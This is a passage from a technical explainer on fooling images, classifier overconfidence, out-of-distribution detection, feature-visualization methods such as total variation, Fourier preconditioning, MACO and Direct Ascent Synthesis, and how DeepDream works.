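zₖ = vₖ · x + aₖ

Switching units on or off moves the network to a different linear function, so the space of inputs breaks up into regions with one set of linear functions each. The number of regions is finite, and each is convex, which means that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it. Now follow the ray αx outwards from the origin. Once it leaves a region it cannot come back, because convexity would have kept it inside all along. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must end up in one that it never leaves. From there on, the logits are

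zₖ = α (vₖ · x) + aₖ

and the class with the largest vₖ · x pulls ahead of the others in proportion to α. Ties occur only for a negligible share of directions, provided that no two classes have identical weights in that region. Softmax turns an ever-growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

Suppose the constants aₖ are zero and an input gives the logits (0.3, 0.1, 0). The top class gets a probability of 39%, barely better than chance among three classes. Multiplying the input by 50 gives (15, 5, 0) and raises that probability above 99.99%, although the larger input contains no new evidence. Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only means that the input must be larger to reach the same probability.

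Hein and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. An image with valid pixel values may never lie far enough along the ray, so the theorem alone cannot explain fooling images.

They tried the construction anyway on networks trained on four small datasets. They multiplied random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 on house numbers. They then clipped the values to the legal range, and the networks were still more than 95% confident on between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting pictures. After a 28-fold increase, about 96% of the values hit the upper limit, so the house-number network was classifying almost blank white squares as digits with high confidence. The theorem does not guarantee that confidence stays high after clipping, so this result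 is an experimental finding about those particular networks.

### How common high scores are

Together, these explanations can suggest that a classifier is confident about nearly everything that is not a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks behave sensibly only in a thin region around the training data, and *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) reports that fooling images can be found almost everywhere outside that region.

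ImageNet classifiers are not always confident far from their training data. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested three of them, a vision transformer and two versions of a modern convolutional network, on simple synthetic pictures. The confidence threshold was set to accept 95% of ImageNet photographs. All three networks scored every black, white and grey picture below this threshold, along with at least 97.8% of the pictures of two kinds of noise. The main exception was one of the convolutional networks, which accepted 60.5% of another type of synthetic picture.

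Hein and colleagues tested classifiers trained on small image datasets with noise that stayed within the valid pixel range and was not optimized to raise confidence. The average top confidence was 46% for MNIST, 61% for the 100-class CIFAR-100, 72% for house numbers and 83% for CIFAR-10. These figures are worryingly high for noise, but well below 99.99%.

The researchers then started from the same kind of noise and followed the gradient of the confidence for 200 steps, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average confidence rose to 100.0% on all four datasets, but the images still showed no structure that resembled the training data.

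High-scoring images can be extremely rare and still be easy to find. There are more than 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ fooled a classifier, random sampling would almost certainly never find one, but more than 10³⁶¹⁰⁰⁰ would still exist, and following the gradient leads towards them.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, describes a cleaner demonstration by Justin Gilmer and colleagues. They trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres in high-dimensional space a point lies on, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. The network made no errors on 10 million random points. But its decision boundary was an ellipsoid that crossed the spheres in most directions, so it did misclassify some points, which random testing had no realistic chance of finding.

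### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a classifier's confidence is unreliable on unfamiliar pictures, a second check could reject those pictures before anyone relies on the label. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. A detector scores how familiar an input looks and rejects anything below a threshold.

The simplest familiarity score is the classifier's own top probability, which a fooling image is designed to raise. A popular alternative, the energy score, uses the overall level of the logits:

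E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

A low energy is taken as a sign that a picture resembles the training data. Softmax gives the same probabilities for the logits (2, 1, 0) and (−98, −99, −100), but their energies are about −2.4 and 97.6. Energy can therefore expose a picture whose top class wins only because every other class scores even lower. It does not catch a picture whose top class has a very high logit. Other detectors compare a picture's activations inside the network with those of the training data.

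Detectors can fail even on images that weren't designed to fool them. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that some activation-based detectors, including ones that do best on unfamiliar photographs, accepted 100% of black or white pictures with certain networks. They also found that many standard tests were faulty. In a sample from one widely used set of "unfamiliar" photographs, 59.5% contained an object from an ImageNet class, so the test penalized good detectors for correctly accepting them.

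Training the classifier itself to be unsure about noise helps in some respects. Goodfellow's group trained a network that made no errors on random noise, but a single gradient step from the noise still fooled it. Hein and colleagues put the search inside the training. They minimized the usual classification error plus a penalty,

λ · average over noise images Z of [ max over u near Z of log maxₖ pₖ(u) ]

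so at every training step they looked for the most confidently classified picture u near each noise image and pushed its confidence down. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. When they trained on noise without the inner search, a later search still reached 95% to 99% confidence on every dataset except MNIST. With the inner search, confidence after a much longer attack stayed between 1% and 16%, and accuracy on real pictures hardly changed.

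This is the most encouraging result for a defence against optimized noise, but it has clear limits. The attack stayed close to the kind of noise used in training. When the researchers scaled up noise and clipped it as before, the improved house-number network was still more than 95% confident on half of the pictures. The improved CIFAR-10 network was exactly as overconfident as the ordinary one on photographs from CIFAR-100.

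Detectors added to a trained classifier to flag unfamiliar pictures do badly when someone alters the pictures to fool them. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, changed each pixel value in unfamiliar pictures by at most 8/255 to make them look familiar to a CIFAR-10 detector. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random familiar picture as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%. Seven existing detectors fell to between 3% and 20% because they usually rated the altered pictures as more familiar than the truly familiar ones.

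The paper's own detector adds random noise to a picture 25 times and favors pictures whose scores are high and stable. It reached at most 59% under the same attack, and at most 45% on CIFAR-100. Even these figures may overstate its performance, because the attack in these comparisons followed the gradient of the underlying score and did not account for the added noise.

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines energy with two other signals: how close the picture is to a class boundary and how much the prediction changes when the picture is flipped or cropped. On four ImageNet classifiers, its detector had a higher average AUROC than 15 others against attacks that targeted only the classifier. This result gives little idea of how the detector would perform against a search that also tried to make it score pictures as familiar.

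Some researchers instead train the network on attacked pictures to make its detector more robust. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does this and reports averages over six conditions, five of which are attacks. These averages overstate robustness against an attacker who can choose whichever attack works best.

Most of these attacks make small changes to real pictures. A search for fooling images can change every pixel by any amount, which makes its task easier, but it has to fool the classifier and the detector at once. It can do this by adding the detector's score to the number it maximizes. If a detector withstood this, the search would find only pictures that resemble the training data, and the detector would act as a regularizer.

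## What makes optimized images recognizable

Constraints much cruder than a detector can make the search produce pictures of dogs, volcanoes or fruit instead of static. Researchers still have no detector that reliably withstands a search for images that fool it. Some of the cruder constraints penalize busy images, while others only change how the search moves from one image to the next. None of them change the classifier, so it still gives the same score to the static that fooled it before.

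### Where the static comes from

The Fourier transform breaks an image down into striped wave patterns of different widths. Low-frequency patterns have broad stripes and carry the large shapes, while the highest-frequency pattern alternates from one pixel to the next. Photographs get most of their contrast from low frequencies, but unconstrained optimization fills an image with high ones.

According to *Feature Visualization*, by Olah and colleagues, an unconstrained search for an image that maximizes a unit's output produces noise, even with a carefully chosen step size. If the search runs for long enough, some of what the unit detects in photographs also appears, but fine patterns dominate the image.

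Olah and colleagues do not fully understand why these patterns form. They think an important part of the cause is strided convolution and pooling, which shrink the picture as it passes through the network. A strided convolution skips positions. For example, if each unit covers three neighbouring pixels in a row and the next unit starts two pixels further on, the units cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on. Pixels 3 and 5 feed two units each, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 feed only one. Backpropagation adds up the gradient from every unit that a pixel feeds, so pixels 3 and 5 tend to get about twice as much gradient as their neighbours.

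Max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small block, has a similar effect. The gradient goes to the pixel with the largest value, and the others in the block get none. The gradient therefore has a checkerboard pattern unrelated to the class, and every step of the search adds this pattern to the image.

This accounts for the texture of the static better than for its high score. Evolution also found high-scoring static, and it used no gradients.

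### Penalties on the image

Most of the early remedies fit one formula. Write a(x) for the score to be raised and R(x) for a measure of how unnatural the image x looks. The search then looks for the image that maximizes

a(x) − λ · R(x)

where the constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0, the search returns static. With a very large λ, it returns whatever image has the lowest penalty, such as a blank grey square, for every class. Developers who train language models against a reward model often use the same form, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model's text.

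Nobody has an exact formula for how natural an image looks, so researchers use stand-ins. Simonyan and colleagues used the simplest one in 2013, an L2 penalty, which is the sum of the squared pixel values:

maximize z(x) − λ‖x‖₂²

Here z is the logit of the chosen class, and the pixel values are differences from the average training image. The optimization started from that average image, where every value is zero. The network was trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and was about as accurate as AlexNet. The resulting images contained recognizable parts, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, often with several views of an object in one image.

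It helps to write out one step of gradient ascent on this penalized score:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − 2ελ) · xₜ + ε · ∂z/∂xₜ

Every step shrinks the whole image slightly towards the average and then adds the gradient. A pixel value lasts only if the gradient keeps pushing it in the same direction, so noise from the starting image fades. If each step shrinks the image by 1%, a value the gradient doesn't reinforce halves in about 69 steps.

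At a peak, the L2 penalty shrinks the image as strongly as the score's gradient pushes it to grow, so 2λx = ∂z/∂x. *Diagnostic Visualization for Deep Neural Networks Using Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2018) points out that the finished image is therefore a scaled copy of the gradient. Each pixel differs from the average in proportion to how strongly the score responds to it.

The L2 penalty is limited because it ignores how the pixels are arranged. A row of 224 pixels, 112 black (0) and 112 white (1), has the same penalty whether it has a single edge in the middle or alternates from pixel to pixel.

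### Blurring and total variation

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, used a more flexible form in which an operation r acts on the image after each step:

xₜ₊₁ = r(xₜ + ε · ∂a/∂xₜ)

One choice of r is to shrink the pixel values toward zero, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) writes as r(x) = (1 − θ)x. Nguyen and colleagues had already done this in the paper on fooling images. Another choice is to blur the image slightly.

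A simple blur replaces each pixel in a row with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. It completely removes stripes that alternate from pixel to pixel, halves the contrast of stripes that repeat every four pixels, and reduces the contrast of stripes that repeat every 32 pixels by about 1%. If the gradient adds the same contrast to the four-pixel and 32-pixel stripes at every step, and the blur is then applied, the four-pixel stripes stop growing when their contrast equals the amount added in one step, while the 32-pixel stripes grow to about 100 times that. Blurring therefore works like an L2 penalty on each wave pattern, with a heavier penalty at higher frequencies, as Olah and colleagues note.

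Blurring also weakens edges, which are high-frequency features too and are common in photographs. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour, preserves edges better.

Nguyen's group combined several of these operations for gradient ascent on AlexNet. One version shrank the image by 0.1% per step, blurred it, and reset the faintest 20% of pixels to the average. Another used a slightly stronger blur and a smaller step size ε. The blur and the shrinking don't depend on ε, so a smaller step reduces the gradient's effect relative to theirs and constrains the search more. Some of the pictures became clearer as a result.

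Total variation penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels directly. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), by Mahendran and Vedaldi, introduced it for a related task, which is to reconstruct a photograph from the activations it produces in a network. Networks trained to classify may discard much of the fine detail of a photograph, so something else has to supply it. For a grey image with pixel values xᵢⱼ, the penalty is

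R(x) = Σ [ (xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢⱼ)² ]^(β/2)

For a colour picture, the researchers add up the penalties of the three channels. The penalty is now 1 for the row with a single edge and 223 for the alternating row.

The exponent β controls how the penalty treats sharp edges. With β = 1, a jump from 0 to 1 gets the same penalty whether it happens at once or in ten small steps. With β = 2, the penalty is 1 for the sudden jump and only 0.1 for the gradual one, which favors soft transitions. Mahendran and Vedaldi gave up some sharpness by choosing a value above 1, because β = 1 produced artefacts, with the changes concentrated at isolated points and curves.

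### Random shifts, rotations and rescaling

A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel has to line up exactly with the network's weights. Shifting it by one pixel swaps its light and dark stripes, and a unit that responded strongly to it may then respond just as strongly in the opposite direction. The same shift leaves a dog's ear recognizable as an ear.

Researchers exploit this by transforming the image at random before each step, so that the search maximizes an average:

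average over random transformations τ of a(τ(x))

The transformations also move the picture relative to the checkerboard in the gradient, so the checkerboard lands in a different place each time. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* were made in 2,560 steps. Each step shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The paper reports that even small transformations are very effective, especially when combined with a penalty on high frequencies.

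Averaging over random shifts hides noise, but if a unit really depends on fine detail at an exact position, the averaging hides that dependence just as thoroughly.

Random shifts do not stop the search from repeating a motif. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) addresses this with a five-phase schedule that steers the search toward a single object near the centre. In the third phase, the search updates only patches whose centres lie within a small central square. The fourth phase updates only the centre for 30 steps, and the fifth sharpens the whole image for 10 more. The resulting images have far fewer duplicated fragments. But the schedule only keeps the search from adding features such as extra pairs of ears, which may raise the network's output as much as before.

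### Learned priors

The strongest regularizers are themselves neural networks trained on photographs. In 2016 Anh Nguyen and colleagues used a generator, the half of a generative adversarial network (GAN) that learns to turn a list of numbers into a realistic image. Instead of changing pixels, the search changes the generator's input u:

maximize a(G(u)) over u

where G(u) is the image that the generator produces. The search can then reach only images that the generator is able to make.

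Another approach maximizes log p(y|x) + log p(x), where y is the chosen class and p(x) is the probability of image x under a learned model. The sum equals log p(x, y), so the classifier and the image model together act as a generative model of the class. Maximizing the sum gives the most probable image of the class, which may not be a typical one.

Learned priors produce the most photorealistic pictures, but they make it hard to tell what the classifier contributed. For example, if a classifier recognizes bells only by their metallic shine, a generator trained on photographs may have few ways to make that shine without drawing a whole bell. A viewer who sees the bell would wrongly conclude that the classifier has learned its shape. Olah and colleagues place the methods on a spectrum from no constraint, which gives adversarial patterns, to looking up the training photographs that score highest.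 A strong learned prior is close to the lookup end. With any of these methods, a recognizable picture may not faithfully show how the network treats photographs.

### Changing the path

Olah and colleagues got their largest improvement from a method that penalizes nothing. They stored the image as the strengths of its wave patterns instead of as pixel values, and scaled those strengths so that low frequencies were easier to change. The image is

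x = F⁻¹(w · v)

where v is the list of numbers that the search adjusts, w is a fixed list of scale factors that are larger for lower frequencies, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns the strengths of the patterns back into pixels.

Suppose that there are only two wave patterns, one low and one high in frequency, and that the score would rise equally fast with the strength of either. A search on the strengths themselves changes both by the same amount. Now suppose the search is on v instead, and w is 10 for the low-frequency pattern and 1 for the other. The low-frequency pattern's entry in v has ten times the gradient, and each unit of change in that entry changes the image ten times as much. The low-frequency pattern therefore grows 100 times as fast.

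Optimizing the strengths of wave patterns instead of individual pixel values is what researchers call preconditioning. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so a search that treats pixels as independent changes the image in ways that photographs rarely vary. The strengths of the wave patterns are uncorrelated as long as neighbouring pixels are related in the same way everywhere in the picture. The three colour channels remain correlated, so Olah's group measured that correlation in the training set and removed it too.

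Every image still has exactly one list v, and its score is unchanged. The score therefore peaks at the same images, but the search moves in a different direction and may reach a different peak. Blurring the gradient before each step is also a form of preconditioning. Blurring the image instead acts as a penalty, because it keeps removing fine detail even when the gradient consistently adds it.

The step's direction can also make the static worse. A step that changes every pixel by the same amount, like the step along the sign of the gradient that Goodfellow's group used, produces more high-frequency patterns than a step along the gradient itself.

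Olah and colleagues could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also steers it to different peaks. The ordinary search kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it was slow and might eventually reach the same pictures. But with all other regularizers switched off, preconditioning still seemed to reduce the static, which suggests that it steers the search to other peaks.

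The method used to make an image recognizable affects what the image shows about the classifier. A penalty or an average over random shifts changes the quantity being maximized, so the result is a peak of a function other than the classifier's output. A generator excludes most images from the search. Preconditioning leaves the high-scoring static in the search space, but the optimization ends before reaching it.

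### Fixing the spectrum

Preconditioning and random transformations worked well on the networks of 2017 but much less well on later ones. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin et al., 2023) applied both methods to a vision transformer and averaged the strength of each frequency component over visualizations of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The images had far more high-frequency content than photographs do. The researchers had not seen this excess in visualizations of older networks such as LeNet.

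Their method, MACO, fixes the strengths outright. The Fourier transform gives two numbers for each wave pattern, a magnitude r, which is how strong the stripes are, and a phase φ, which is where they lie. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

maximize, over φ, the average over random τ of a(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))))

Fixing the magnitude and optimizing only the phase halves the number of values to optimize and removes the need to choose λ. The researchers kept phase free because experiments on human vision had found that people rely on phase much more than on magnitude to recognize objects. Their only random transformations were added noise and crops that cover about a quarter of the picture on average.

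Fel and colleagues used MACO and Olah's method to make images for 500 classes on each of three networks, then showed them to six other classifiers. These gave the intended label to 48% to 97% of the MACO images, depending on the pair of networks, and to 20% to 64% of the images made with Olah's method. MACO scored higher in all 18 comparisons. This is good evidence that its images depend less on the quirks of one network. It is weaker evidence that people can recognize them, since networks can also agree on pictures that nobody can recognize.

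Constraining images to the spectrum of natural images may also hide useful information. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may have to depart from that spectrum, for instance to show that a network relies on a misleading cue.

### Building an image from coarse to fine

Fort and Whitaker obtained recognizable pictures from CLIP, the model that scores how well an image matches a caption, without fixing the spectrum or using a generator. Their method, Direct Ascent Synthesis, represents a picture as a sum of many pictures of different sizes:

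x = ½ + ½ · tanh( Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ) )

Each Pᵣ is a colour image of r × r pixels, with sizes from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224. The program enlarges them all to 224 × 224, adds them up, and applies the tanh function to bring the sum into the valid range of pixel values. The search adjusts all the Pᵣ at once to raise the cosine similarity between the embedding of the resulting image and that of a caption.

If the sum includes every size in between, the search adjusts about 11.3 million numbers to produce an image made of 150,528. The largest component alone could produce any image, including static, so the search can still reach every image that a direct search could. The representation changes the path the search takes, much as preconditioning does.

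A single gradient step shows why the method favours large shapes. Suppose that enlarging a component copies its values. The single pixel of the 1 × 1 component then affects all 50,176 pixels of the picture, and its gradient is the sum of theirs. If the gradient is the same at every pixel, so that the whole picture gets brighter, the 1 × 1 component changes 50,176 times as much as any one pixel of the largest component. When neighbouring pixels have opposite gradients, the contributions cancel and the 1 × 1 component does not change. Components of intermediate size favour patterns of intermediate width in the same way. This explains the bias, though Fort and Whitaker say they lack a complete theory of why the method avoids adversarial patterns so well.

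Optimizing an image took 100 steps, which needs only seconds on one graphics processor. Each step averaged the gradient over three CLIP models and 32 copies of the image, each copy with a random shift of up to 56 pixels and added noise. In these experiments, both the shifts and the noise were necessary. A single CLIP model was enough, but some CLIP models gave particularly bad results for no obvious reason.

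The researchers also added captions of their own. They subtracted some of the score for "Optical Character Recognition", because CLIP also gives a high score to a picture of the caption written out in words, and some of the score for "multiple exposure", to prevent overlapping images. They added terms such as "volumetric lighting" to improve the look. Like the shifts, these extra captions are part of the regularizer. They make the pictures better illustrations but less direct evidence of what CLIP associates with the main caption.

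An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, compared three pictures. Optimizing pixels directly gave noise-like patterns. Adding the random changes and the three models gave some structure but no coherent scene. The full method gave a natural-looking picture. The comparison was by eye, with no scores for the pictures.

The finished pictures also have a natural spectrum. In photographs, the power of a wave pattern (its squared magnitude) falls roughly as 1/f² with its frequency f, so doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. Fort and Whitaker found about the same slope in the image they analysed, although the method did not require it. A natural spectrum is not enough to make a picture recognizable, because a picture with the right magnitudes but random phases looks like a cloudy texture.

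The content of the pictures is the stronger evidence. Four runs with the caption "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland" gave four different scenes, each with a plume that fits the landscape. For national flags, the method drew a recognizable Swiss cross and the stars on the Brazilian flag. From only the 512 numbers of a photograph's embedding, it recovered the main contents, layout and colours of the photograph, which consists of 150,528 numbers.

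Random shifts and a sum of blurry and sharp pictures contain no information about volcanoes or flags, so that information must come from CLIP. Fort and Whitaker conclude that the division between discriminative and generative models is less sharp than researchers have assumed. Their results support the claim that a model trained only to match pictures with captions holds a great deal of information about how scenes look. But a generative model also has to assign low probability to static. Fort and Whitaker describe the images that match an embedding as a mixture of interpretable pictures and noise-like patterns, and finding the interpretable ones requires the multi-scale search.

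### The same method on vision-language models

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) used Direct Ascent Synthesis to study Gemma 3 and InternVL 3, two models that take both images and text as input. They asked whether such a model represents the word "Jupiter" and a picture of Jupiter similarly, and at which layer the similarity begins.

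They fed the word to the model, recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted the average for 100 other words to get a vector specific to that word. Then, starting from a grey image, they searched for one whose activations at the same layer pointed in the same direction as that vector. They gave more weight to the middle of the picture to encourage a single object, much as the 2016 schedule had. They repeated this for over 100 concepts at seven layers of Gemma 3, and judged each picture by asking GPT-5, which had played no part in the search, to guess what it showed.

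At the first layer, GPT-5 named the intended animal for more than half of the animal pictures, the season for about 70% of the season pictures and the activity for about half of the activity pictures. It almost never recognized famous people or nationalities. These figures come from a lenient test in which the question included the category, as in "What animal is in the image?" There are only four seasons, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. Without the hint, GPT-5 reliably recognized only the animals.

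If GPT-5 names the right concept, the picture must contain some trace of it. Failure could just mean that the search went wrong, so Wybitul and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound. Some of the pictures contained the written name of the concept instead of an image of it, as happened with CLIP. The researchers also say that many of the pictures GPT-5 recognized would not be easy for people to recognize. The multi-scale search seems to produce images that other models can recognize more reliably than images that people can recognize.

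### What recognizability costs in score

Few researchers report the scores that a search reaches with and without a constraint, but two of the papers allow a comparison.

When Nguyen and colleagues added an L2 penalty to their gradient ascent on AlexNet, the average confidence fell from 99.99% to 98.591%. In odds, that is a drop from about 10,000 to 1 to about 70 to 1, and the true gap may be larger because the unconstrained search stopped as soon as it reached 99.99%. The penalized images still typically scored higher than the photographs that AlexNet labels correctly, so an image made with a mild penalty can show some recognizable features and keep a very high score. With the strongest blurring, however, many classes never reached 99%.

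Fel and colleagues compared logits, which have no such ceiling, on FlexiViT, a vision transformer. The table also gives two measures of how far the images are from ImageNet photographs. FID compares a whole set of images with a set of photographs, while the other measures how far each image is from photographs of its class in the network's internal representations. On both measures, lower scores mean more natural images.

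| Search | Logit reached | FID | Distance from class photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO with random crops and noise | 5.05 | 208.1 | 617.9 |
| MACO with noise only | 8.18 | 299.2 | 680.1 |
| MACO with neither | 11.7 | 324.5 | 707.3 |
| Olah's Fourier method with random transformations | 3.22 | 259.0 | 673.3 |
| Olah's Fourier method without them | 12.4 | 312.5 | 735.9 |

The random transformations account for most of the loss in logit. Without them, MACO's logit more than doubles and that of Olah's method almost quadruples, but the images are further from photographs on both measures. If the other logits stayed the same, MACO's increase from 5.05 to 11.7 would multiply the odds of the class by about 770. Fel and colleagues describe this trade-off as inherent, since plausible images do not necessarily have the highest logits.

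Fixing the spectrum lowers the maximized output much less. Without random transformations, MACO reached 11.7, against 12.4 for a search that could also change the magnitudes. But the two measures differ on which of those two sets of images is more natural, so fixing the spectrum does little by itself to keep the images close to photographs. MACO's images also depend on the crops and noise. The experiment covers one network, and none of its five searches is a plain search over pixels, so the size of the trade-off could differ for other networks and search methods.

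The fooling image that Freiberger's group made still scores higher in CLIP than famous paintings do for their own titles. Fort and Whitaker's success in drawing volcanoes does not lower its score.

In a small test, Wybitul and colleagues found that noise can rank above photographs even without a search. They compared Gemma 3's activations for the words "apple" and "orange" with its activations for 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of random static. In most layers, each word was closer to the matching fruit than to the other fruit. In the middle layers, about 15 to 22, both words were closer to the static than to either set of photographs. The picture search also failed for almost every concept at layers 15 and 20. InternVL 3 had neither problem, so they may be specific to Gemma.

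In the layers where the search worked, the model could distinguish apples from oranges, which was enough to steer an image towards one or the other. A search can produce a recognizable apple if, among the images the constraints allow, changes that raise the score also make the image look more like an apple. The score doesn't have to rank every image correctly, and an unrecognizable image may still score much higher.

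## DeepDream: amplifying what a layer already detects

In DeepDream, the user supplies a photograph and chooses a layer of the network, and the program changes the photograph so that whatever already activates the layer activates it more strongly. This differs from most of the searches so far, in which the researcher picks a target in advance, such as a class, a single unit or a caption.

Alexander Mordvintsev, a Google engineer in Zurich, wrote the first version of DeepDream in May 2015. He told Bailey (2019), in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*, that he had been trying to make a network add realistic detail to a photograph. The network added detail, but not the kind he expected. Miller, in *DeepDream*, describes an early result made from a picture of a cat, which came out with two sets of eyes on its head, another set on its haunches and dog-like features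 all over its body.

### Why the objective uses squares

Write aᵢ(x) for the activation of unit i in the chosen layer when the input is the image x. DeepDream changes x to raise

½ · Σᵢ aᵢ(x)²

where the sum runs over every unit in the layer, at every position in the picture. The gradient is

Σᵢ aᵢ · ∂aᵢ/∂x

so each unit's own gradient gets multiplied by its current activation. A unit at 3 counts three times as much as a unit at 1, and a unit at 0 does not count at all.

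Suppose one unit responds to birds and has an activation of 3, and another responds to fish and has an activation of 1. Brightening a pixel by 1 raises the bird unit's activation by 1 and lowers the fish unit's by 1. The gradient for that pixel is 3 − 1 = 2, so the program brightens it. With a step size of 0.1, the activations become 3.2 and 0.8. The gradient is now 2.4, and the next step takes them to 3.44 and 0.56. After four steps the fish unit is off and the bird unit is above 4. If the program raised the plain sum of the activations instead, the two effects would cancel and the pixel would not change.

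*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the blog post that introduced the method to the public, sums up the instruction to the network as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" It illustrates the same feedback loop with a cloud that looks slightly like a bird. Each pass makes the cloud more bird-like, which strengthens the response to birds on the next pass, until a detailed bird appears.

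A bird that DeepDream brings out in a photograph need not be related to the label the network would give that photograph. A layer in the middle of a network responds weakly to many things at once, and most of these responses are normally outweighed in later layers. DeepDream stops at the chosen layer and amplifies these weak responses.

### The program as Google released it

Google released the code on 1 July 2015, 13 days after the post. The notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, uses GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, and its default layer is one called inception_4c, around the middle of the network. Each step of the search works as follows:

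1. Shift the picture by a random amount, up to 32 pixels in each direction. Pixels that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite one.
2. Run the picture forward through the network as far as the chosen layer.
3. Set the gradient at that layer equal to the activations themselves, and run backpropagation down to the pixels to get the gradient g.
4. Add 1.5 · g / (average of |g|) to the picture.
5. Undo the shift and clip the pixel values to the valid range.

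The squares enter at the third step, because the derivative of ½a² is a. The objective is called the L2 norm in the notebook, which is the square root of the sum of squares. This makes no difference here, because the gradient of the norm points in the same direction as the gradient of the sum of squares, and the fourth step discards the gradient's overall size.

Dividing by the average of |g| also means that every step changes pixel values by the same average amount, 1.5 on the scale from 0 to 255, whichever layer the user picks. The whole change that Szegedy's group used to make AlexNet label photographs "ostrich" was about that size, and a default DeepDream run takes 40 such steps. People can see the result because the steps add up and because the random shifts suppress fine noise, as in other feature visualizations.

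The program takes ten of these steps at each of four picture sizes, which the notebook calls octaves. A unit responds to a patch of fixed pixel size, so the size of the picture determines how much of the scene one object can fill. The sample photograph, a cloudy sky, is 1,024 pixels wide, and the program starts from a copy about 373 pixels wide. A dog's face 100 pixels across spans more than a quarter of that copy's width but about a tenth of the full picture's.

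After ten steps, the program subtracts the small photograph from the altered one. The difference, or "detail", contains only what the search has added. The program enlarges the detail by a factor of 1.4, adds it to a sharper copy of the photograph at the new size, and takes ten more steps. Enlarging the altered picture instead would blur the photograph. By the last octave, the dog's face is about 274 pixels wide, and the later steps may have added smaller eyes and faces inside it, which give the pictures their fractal look.

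To make a video, the notebook crops 5% from the width and height of each finished picture, enlarges the rest to fill the frame, and runs the program on the result. After 100 repetitions, the frame covers what was originally a strip of sky about six pixels wide, so practically nothing in it comes from the photograph. According to the notebook, some patterns come up more often than others, which suggests that many different starting pictures lead to the same few patterns.

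The user can also steer the search with a second picture, called a guide. For each position in the photograph, the program finds the position in the guide whose activations have the largest dot product with the photograph's, and pushes the photograph's activations in the direction of the guide's. With a picture of flowers as the guide, the search adds flower-like detail to the sky.

The exact settings matter less than the general scheme. The later tutorial TensorFlow's *DeepDream* changes nearly all of them:

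| Setting | Google's notebook | TensorFlow's tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Network | GoogLeNet | InceptionV3 |
| Quantity raised | Squared activations of one layer | Average activations of two layers, added together |
| Picture sizes | 4, each 1.4 times the last | 5, each 1.3 times the last |
| Steps at each size | 10 | 100 |
| Typical change per step, out of 255 | 1.5 | About 1.3 |
| Fresh copy of the photograph at each size | Yes | No |

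The tutorial maximizes the average activation without squaring it, and still turns a photograph of a labrador into a DeepDream image. This works partly because an inactive ReLU unit passes back no gradient, so raising the average also strengthens only the units that already respond. Squaring the activations also favors the strongest of these units.

### What different layers and training sets produce

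Mordvintsev and colleagues got strokes and ornamental patterns when they amplified the lower layers, which respond to edges and their orientations. Amplifying higher layers produced complex shapes and whole objects, often mixed together. They gave names such as "Pig-Snail" and "Dog-Fish" to some of the creatures that appeared in the clouds.

The photograph affects what appears and where. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. This fits the objective, because a shape can only grow into something the layer already responds to slightly.

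The training set determines which objects can appear. The researchers attributed the animals in their clouds to the network having learned mostly from images of animals. "Mostly" would be a slight overstatement for ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, of which *Bugs in the Data* (2022) counts 398 as animals. Dogs are heavily represented, though. In 2012 the organizers of the ImageNet competition replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Mordvintsev told Bailey that there are 120 dog categories, and he blamed them for the dog faces.

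An independent check supports him. The blog post *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016) used gradient ascent to make an image for each of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-S, another ImageNet network. Judging by eye, it counted about 50 channels that respond to dog features and only one that clearly responds to cats. That tenth of the channels is close to the dogs' 12% share of the classes. The post also made images for channels in GoogLeNet's layer 4c, the notebook's default, starting from random noise. Some of them contained "puppyslugs", the popular name for DeepDream's dog-faced blobs, so puppyslugs can appear without a starting photograph and without raising a whole layer at once.

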